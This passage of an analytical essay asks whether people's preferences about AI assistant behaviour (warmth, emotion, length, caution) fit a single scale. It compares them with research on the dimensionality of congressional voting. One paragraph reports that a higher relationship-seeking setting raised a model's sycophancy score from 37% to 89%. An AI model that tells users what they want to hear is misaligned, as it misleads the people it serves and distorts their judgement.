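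This kind of double peak appears only if a moderate miss is nearly as bad as a large one. If Yusuf's dissatisfaction grew with the square of the distance from his ideal length for each task, 450 words would be his favorite fixed length, and his total satisfaction would fall steadily on both sides of it. Squared-distance curves always add up to a curve with one peak, so researchers who assume them for every task can't find a double peak of this kind.

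Preferences for emotional tone also depend on the situation. Huang and colleagues found that people's choices varied more across twelve situations than chance would explain (p = 0.002). Participants tended to prefer deep emotion for a promotion or a dream job, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. However, no two situations differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons, so the evidence that the situation matters is stronger than the evidence about which tone suits each one. A setting that adapts to the situation would suit people whose preferences vary this way better than any fixed level.

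### Settings that change several traits at once

A single setting can change several things that people notice. When Kirk and colleagues raised their model's relationship-seeking setting from −1.5 to +1.5, its score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89%. Suppose someone's enjoyment rises 10 points with each step up in warmth but drops 25 points once she notices the flattery, at the fourth of five levels. Her ratings would be 0, 10, 20, 5 and 15, with peaks at the third and fifth levels.

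A single setting can adjust several traits at once. If a person has one ideal point in the space of those traits and prefers whatever is closer to it, her preferences over the setting are single-peaked when it moves along a straight line through that space, but may not be when its path bends.

Across the introverted, average and extraverted chatbots in Völkel and colleagues' study, enthusiasm probably rose while self-disclosure fell and then rose. The introverted chatbot mentioned an interest in psychology and reading, the average one revealed nothing about itself, and the extraverted one revealed the most. Suppose their levels of enthusiasm are 0, 1 and 2, and their levels of self-disclosure are 1, 0 and 2, in that order. A user whose ideal is 1.2 for enthusiasm and 1.5 for self-disclosure is at a distance of 1.30 from the introverted chatbot, 1.51 from the average one and 0.94 from the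 extraverted one, so she ranks the average chatbot last even though she has only one ideal point. Testing each trait separately would avoid this problem.

### Peaks that move with experience

People's favorite level can change as they use an assistant. In Huang and colleagues' study, 23 of 51 people named a different preferred style after a session of about an hour. Fourteen moved toward more emotion, including all six who had initially preferred unemotional replies, and nine moved from deep to moderate emotion.

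The lead of the relationship-seeking versions shrank during the four-week trial, which suggests that the preferred setting became colder over time. For example, if a parabola peaks at +0.5 and gives those versions an average lead of 11 points, tilting it until the lead is 4 points, with the same curvature, moves its peak to about +0.2. The curve that Kirk and colleagues fitted is less symmetrical, so the actual shift may have been different.

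Preferences can be single-peaked on any given day even if the peak moves over time, but the median then depends on when the developer asks. People would probably vote for a warmer assistant after one conversation than after a month. The assistant people already use can also affect what they want. Four weeks with the relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with the cold versions, while a single session made no detectable difference a month later. A developer who sets a default and later surveys users about it may partly be measuring the effect of that default.

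### Settings in current products

Kirk and colleagues note that major AI providers have begun to let users choose their assistant's persona, with options ranging from warm and friendly to professional and robotic. They cite OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. These personas may not fall along a single axis, since a friendly persona and a professional one can differ in humor, length and formality at the same time.

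If each user can choose a level, the developer doesn't have to find one that suits everybody. Group preferences still matter for the default, for limits on what users may choose, and for assistants that a school or company sets up for many people. The default probably matters most, because many people never change it. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, fairly close to the level with the highest average engagement.

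Records of users' settings would show their favorite levels but not their second choices, which are needed to detect double peaks. Providers could learn more by asking volunteers to try every level of one setting on the same kinds of request, rank the levels, and repeat the exercise some weeks later. With five levels, only 13% of random rankings would be single-peaked on the intended axis, so a high share among the volunteers' rankings would be strong evidence that the setting works as a single scale.

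## Why legislatures may be a poor guide to disputes over AI behavior

Votes in legislatures look one-dimensional largely because of political parties, and people who judge AI responses have no parties to organize them. Party leaders press members to vote together, decide which bills reach a vote and combine unrelated issues into one program. But pressure from leaders explains only part of the pattern, because state legislators' survey answers also fit one dimension well. Politicians seem to have learned which opinions go together, and AI users could learn something similar.

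### How party discipline can hide five dimensions

Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans vote repeatedly on five issues, and the parties take opposite sides on each. Members' private opinions are unrelated to party, so half of each party agrees with its position on any issue, and a member's view on one issue doesn't help predict her view on another. Members who agree with their party always vote with it, and those who disagree give in to their leaders 80% of the time. Members therefore vote with their party 90% of the time on average (50% + 0.8 × 50%).

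A scale with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other classifies about 90% of these votes correctly. Guessing the majority side gets about 52% right, so the scale's aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) is about 0.79. Lo's artificial votes, which really were one-dimensional, gave almost the same figures. Votes on two issues have a correlation of 0.64, although the private opinions on those issues are uncorrelated.

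Adding dimensions would hardly improve the classification rate. A Democrat who privately disagrees with her party on taxes still votes with it on 80% of tax bills, so the party's position is the best guess for every vote she casts. Her disagreement would still be detectable, because in 100 votes on taxes she would defect about 20 times, while a Democrat who agreed with the party never would. A researcher who studied each party separately could find five such patterns of defection.

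### Evidence on party pressure

Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, found strong evidence of party pressure in nearly every Congress from 1871 to 1995. They estimated members' preferences from lopsided votes, where leaders have little reason to apply pressure, and then checked whether party still helped predict close votes. In the postwar House, pressure was especially common on procedural votes and, by subject, on budgets, taxes and social welfare. It was rare on civil rights and on moral and religious issues, and absent on gun control, so party pressure can't be the only reason votes on different subjects line up.

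McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, replied that Snyder and Groseclose's method exaggerates the effect of party. They gave each party its own cutting line on every vote, so that a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideal point could fall on opposite sides. This improved the fit to House votes from 1947 to 1998 only marginally, if at all. Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, rejected their critics' claim that the method was significantly less accurate for moderates than for extremists.

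Both sides accept that party matters. McCarty and colleagues also studied members who switched parties, and concluded that party discipline affects where a member's ideal point lies. If so, a legislator's estimated position partly reflects her party's influence. In the five-issue example, separate cutting lines for each party would add nothing, because the scale already puts the parties at opposite ends.

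The American Civil War provides something close to an experiment on how parties affect voting in legislatures. *Political Parties, Congressional Politics, and the American Civil War* (Jenkins and Napolio, 2023) compares the US Congress, which had two strong parties, with the Confederate Congress, which had none. The two had nearly identical rules and dealt with the same main issues, including conscription and war finance. Voting in the US House had significantly more spatial structure. Members who moved from the US House to the Confederate House showed no continuity in how they voted. If a fixed personal ideology had produced their earlier voting patterns, some of those patterns should have continued after the move.

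But the Confederate Congress also had no Northern members, and the Confederate constitution banned protective tariffs and federal funding of internal improvements such as canals, the main issues that had divided Southern Democrats from Southern Whigs. Voting may have lost its structure partly because the old disputes had disappeared along with the parties.

Parties also fight over matters with little ideological content. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee argues that many Senate disputes come from competition for power, since senators can gain by embarrassing their opponents even when they agree on the issue. Roll Call's *Ideology Isn't Source of All Partisanship* (2013) describes a similar case in the House, where a bill for dams, harbors and other water projects passed 417 to 3, although only two Democrats had broken with their party in the earlier vote on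 the rules for debating it. In the 2011–12 Congress, votes on rules for debate made up 17% of all votes that set most Democrats against most Republicans. NOMINATE treats these votes the same way as votes on the size of the welfare state.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in a 2005 book that majority-party leaders keep bills off the floor if most of their party opposes them. There would then be many recorded votes on issues that unite the majority party against the minority, but few on issues that split it. *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, by Keith Dougherty, Michael Lynch and Anthony Madonna, uses House votes from 1875 to 1997 to argue that this can make disagreement among members look one-dimensional when it has many dimensions.

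Combining all the votes from a Congress can hide dimensions too. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2016) analyzed votes from 1955 to 2008 one bill or policy area at a time. Most major bills and policy areas had more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions faded as the researchers pooled more votes. *Dimensions, issues, and bills* (Crespin and Rohde, 2010) found the same pattern in votes on the 13 annual spending bills over eight Congresses. Representatives did not keep a consistent ideological order from one spending area to the next.

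Pooling votes from many bills can hide a second dimension because that dimension can differ from bill to bill. Suppose a Congress votes ten times on each of 100 bills, and three of the ten votes on each bill depend on an issue specific to that bill, such as which states get a new dam. That issue explains 30% of the votes on its own bill but only 0.3% of all 1,000 votes. However, a two-dimensional model can easily fit noise when a bill has only a few votes, so some of the complexity found in single bills may not be real.

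A developer writing rules for medical answers also has to choose whether to estimate a scale from every kind of conversation or only from medical ones. A scale estimated from every kind could predict people's choices on average and still miss what they disagree about in medicine.

### Bargains and packages

Vote trading can link unrelated issues. In 1964, urban House Democrats supported wheat and cotton subsidies in exchange for rural Democrats' support for a food stamp program. If urban members care only about food stamps and rural members only about subsidies, a trade makes both groups vote yes on both bills. The votes then correlate strongly, although nobody's opinion on one issue depends on their opinion on the other.

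Parties turn political bargains into lasting packages of positions. Between about 1940 and 1966, the main dimension of congressional voting explained almost none of the variation in House votes on civil rights. Civil rights and abortion later became part of that dimension. The political scientist Hans Noel compared how American pundits grouped issues with how House members voted on them. In his account, pundits were combining liberal views on race and economics before the Democratic Party did. If he is right, parties can adopt packages that other people put together first.

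### Two parties that are far apart

Votes in a legislature can look one-dimensional even without any pressure on members or control of the agenda. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) simulated legislatures of 101 members who voted only according to their own preferences, with up to 15 independent dimensions. When the parties did not differ, one dimension fit the votes well only if the true number was low. When the parties' average positions were about three standard deviations apart on one to four dimensions, standard measures of fit suggested one or two dimensions whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. The US Senate had a gap of roughly that size in 1959–60, when it was perhaps at its least polarized since World War II.

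Party can predict votes on a bill even when some of its issues do not divide the parties, because most proposals touch several issues and a large gap on some of them outweighs the rest. Suppose a bill depends equally on four unrelated issues, and the parties' averages are four standard deviations apart on two of them and identical on the other two. The parties' average opinions of the whole bill will also be four standard deviations apart, so if the bill divides the chamber evenly, about 98% of members will vote with their party. A scale based on party would describe this vote almost perfectly, although half of the bill's issues do not divide the parties.

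In the simulations, analyzing each party separately gave much better estimates of the true number of dimensions. When Aldrich and colleagues did this for the Senate from 1945 to 2010, they found no trend toward a single dimension within either party, although the chamber as a whole showed a strong trend. Random voting within each party could also make extra dimensions seem necessary. The researchers think random voting doesn't fully explain the result, because senators' positions relative to others in their party are fairly consistent over time.

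### Politicians without a whip

*The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) provides the best evidence that pressure and agenda control alone do not explain one-dimensional voting. Marble and Tyler compared roll calls with surveys, where politicians are not casting a party vote and researchers write the questions. They hid a tenth of the answers at a time, fitted a model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones.

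| People | Questions | Correct with one dimension | Gain over using no scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators, 2005–07 | 645 roll calls | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
| 225 state legislators | 31 survey questions | about 83% | over 20 points |
| Candidates for office | Surveys merged across states and years | about 75% | under 10 points |
| Public, 2012 | 28 survey questions | about 69% | about 7 points |
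| Public, 2012 | 10 bills from Congress | about 71% | about 8 points |

A single scale improved predictions about as much for state legislators answering a survey as for senators casting votes. The public's answers were much harder to predict, even on real bills from Congress, so asking people about Congress's agenda is not enough to make their opinions fit one scale. The scale helped far less for candidates, a result that fits Marble and Tyler's argument less well. But the candidate survey is harder to interpret because 79% of the possible answers were missing.

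The legislators' survey still can't separate personal belief from party influence, because its questions covered subjects such as Medicare and gun control, on which the parties already had positions. Parties and primary voters also help choose legislators, so someone with an unusual mix of views may never win a nomination, whereas AI users aren't selected for their opinions.

In these data, adding dimensions did not improve predictions of the public's answers. Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of scales people share from how much those scales explain, which they call constraint. People can share one scale and still hold mostly individual opinions that it doesn't predict. Lauderdale and colleagues found a larger role for a second dimension in 2014 data, but they did not test it by predicting hidden answers. Without parties, disagreement about AI may therefore consist of one weak scale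 and many separate opinions rather than several neat dimensions.

### How judging AI responses differs from voting on bills

AI users have no party whip, and annotators who don't know one another can't trade votes. The closest equivalent to a party line is a developer's guidelines for annotators. When OpenAI hired people to compare responses for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it selected them partly by how closely their judgments matched its own researchers'. Such selection reduces disagreement in the data without changing what the public wants.

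Replacing the issues in the five-issue example with features of AI responses (length, lists, warmth, caution and political frankness) shows what could happen without a party whip. If annotators had firm and unrelated tastes on all five features, and the two responses in each pair differed in only one, the best single scale would correctly classify about 78% of their choices instead of 90%. Adding dimensions would raise the rate to 100%. Real annotators have not shown this pattern, since personal weights on general directions added nothing measurable in the most careful test.

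That test also found no sign of large camps with opposite tastes. The statistical effect that Aldrich and colleagues describe occurs only when such camps exist, so there is little reason to expect it among these annotators.

Nearly all senators also vote on the same questions, and only about 4% of the votes in Marble and Tyler's Senate data were missing. Annotators judge thousands of different responses, and PRISM participants seldom saw the same ones. Researchers therefore have to guess which choices by different people concern the same issue, and they can miss weak patterns that would be visible in roll calls.

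Legislators need one another's agreement to pass a law that applies to everyone, so they have reason to accept a package that contains things they dislike. A person comparing two AI answers needs nobody's agreement, and can choose a blunt answer about taxes and a gentle one about grief. Much of the disagreement over AI behavior also concerns length, layout or what a request meant. Political parties don't take positions on formatting, and two people who interpret the same request differently may agree about everything else.

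Film ratings may be a closer comparison than legislative votes. Marble and Tyler point out that similar models of Netflix ratings did not start to overfit until they had 30 or 60 dimensions. They suggest that parties sort policies into two competing bundles, while entertainment is much more fragmented. AI responses have no established bundles either. But films differ from one another far more than one assistant's answers do. The Netflix dataset also had about 200 ratings per viewer, while the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, too few for anyone to have found 30 dimensions even if they existed.

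### How disagreement over AI could become one-dimensional

Political cues could give people's preferences about AI behavior a structure they now lack. Politicians have already taken sides on some of this behavior. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard for ideological neutrality, and xAI has marketed its Grok models as an alternative to "woke" assistants. If one party came to favor cautious assistants that correct users' prejudices and the other came to favor permissive ones that don't, people might learn to hold these preferences together, as they learned to connect their views on abortion with their views on taxes.

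Such a package would probably spread unevenly. In Marble and Tyler's 2012 data, one dimension improved predictions by about 13 points among people who clearly identified as liberal or conservative, compared with 7 among the public as a whole. Politically committed users' views might therefore align first. Disputes about refusals or political balance also seem much more likely to follow partisan lines than disputes about response length.

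Companies could simplify disagreement faster than political parties do. If a company lets users adjust only warmth and length, their settings can differ along at most two scales, whatever else they want. In December 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. Users could set each to more, less or default, which allows 81 combinations, but the controls don't cover refusals.

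When a developer chooses a default for one setting, single-peaked user preferences over that setting are enough to prevent majority cycles, but cycles can return when there are two settings. The developer also decides which settings to offer, which gives it the kind of control over the agenda that party leaders have in a legislature. If users disagree mainly about political frankness and the developer offers only a warmth setting, their choices will look orderly because they can't express their main disagreement.

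Two competing products could have a similar effect. Suppose one company sells a warm, cautious assistant and its only rival sells a blunt, permissive one. A user who wants blunt but cautious answers has to give up one or the other, and a record of which product people chose would show only one dimension of disagreement. Users who can switch assistants for different tasks are less constrained than legislators who must accept or reject a whole bill.

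Discussion is the remaining way for people to come to share an axis. Deliberative polls produced the largest gains in single-peakedness on unfamiliar issues, and the public has rarely discussed how an assistant should behave. General rules are more promising to discuss than single responses because everyone can consider the same short list. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. They found broad agreement on most rules and two groups that differed on some. But participants voted on one rule at a time, which can't show whether their preferences were single-peaked, and the software always sorts voters into at least two groups.

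These possibilities give developers reason to keep measuring disagreement over AI behavior, since a preference dataset from one year may not describe preferences the next. They do not justify assuming, based on congressional votes, that this disagreement is one-dimensional today.

### The cases compared

The table includes cases from all the main kinds of evidence. "Not testable" means that the data lack the rankings or comparisons needed for the test.

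| Who chose | Among what | Who selected the options | Dimensions found | Single peaks | Majority cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Yea or nay on bills | Mainly party leaders and committees | One or two overall, often more within a bill | Assumed by standard models | One disputed case, from 1956 |
| 1,137 Americans in 2014 | Seven policies on each of 13 issues | Researcher | One weak scale, second disputed | Not testable | Not testable |
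| Dublin voters in 2002 who ranked everyone | 9 or 12 candidates | Parties and independents | Not counted; two axes fit more ballots but rule out less | Tested: 3% or fewer fit one axis | Not reported |
| Participants in nine deliberative polls | Three to five policies per issue | Organizers | Not counted | Tested: share fitting the best axis usually rose with discussion | Condorcet winner on all 13 issues |
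| Likely US voters | No AI regulation, standards or a ban | Advocacy group | Not counted; other AI polls suggest at least two | Pairwise answers fit one axis | None |
| Community Alignment annotators | Four responses to a prompt | Researchers, using one AI model | No reliable count | Not testable | Not testable |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | Two models' answers | Website chose models, visitors wrote prompts | Not counted; one score per model fits well | Not testable | Some, mostly among nearly tied models |
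| 2,028 UK adults | Rated one of five levels of relationship-seeking | Researchers, using one dial | One, by design | Average ratings peaked; individuals not testable | Not testable |
| 34 chatbot users | Three levels of extraversion | Researchers | One intended | Tested: 44% fit the intended axis | None |
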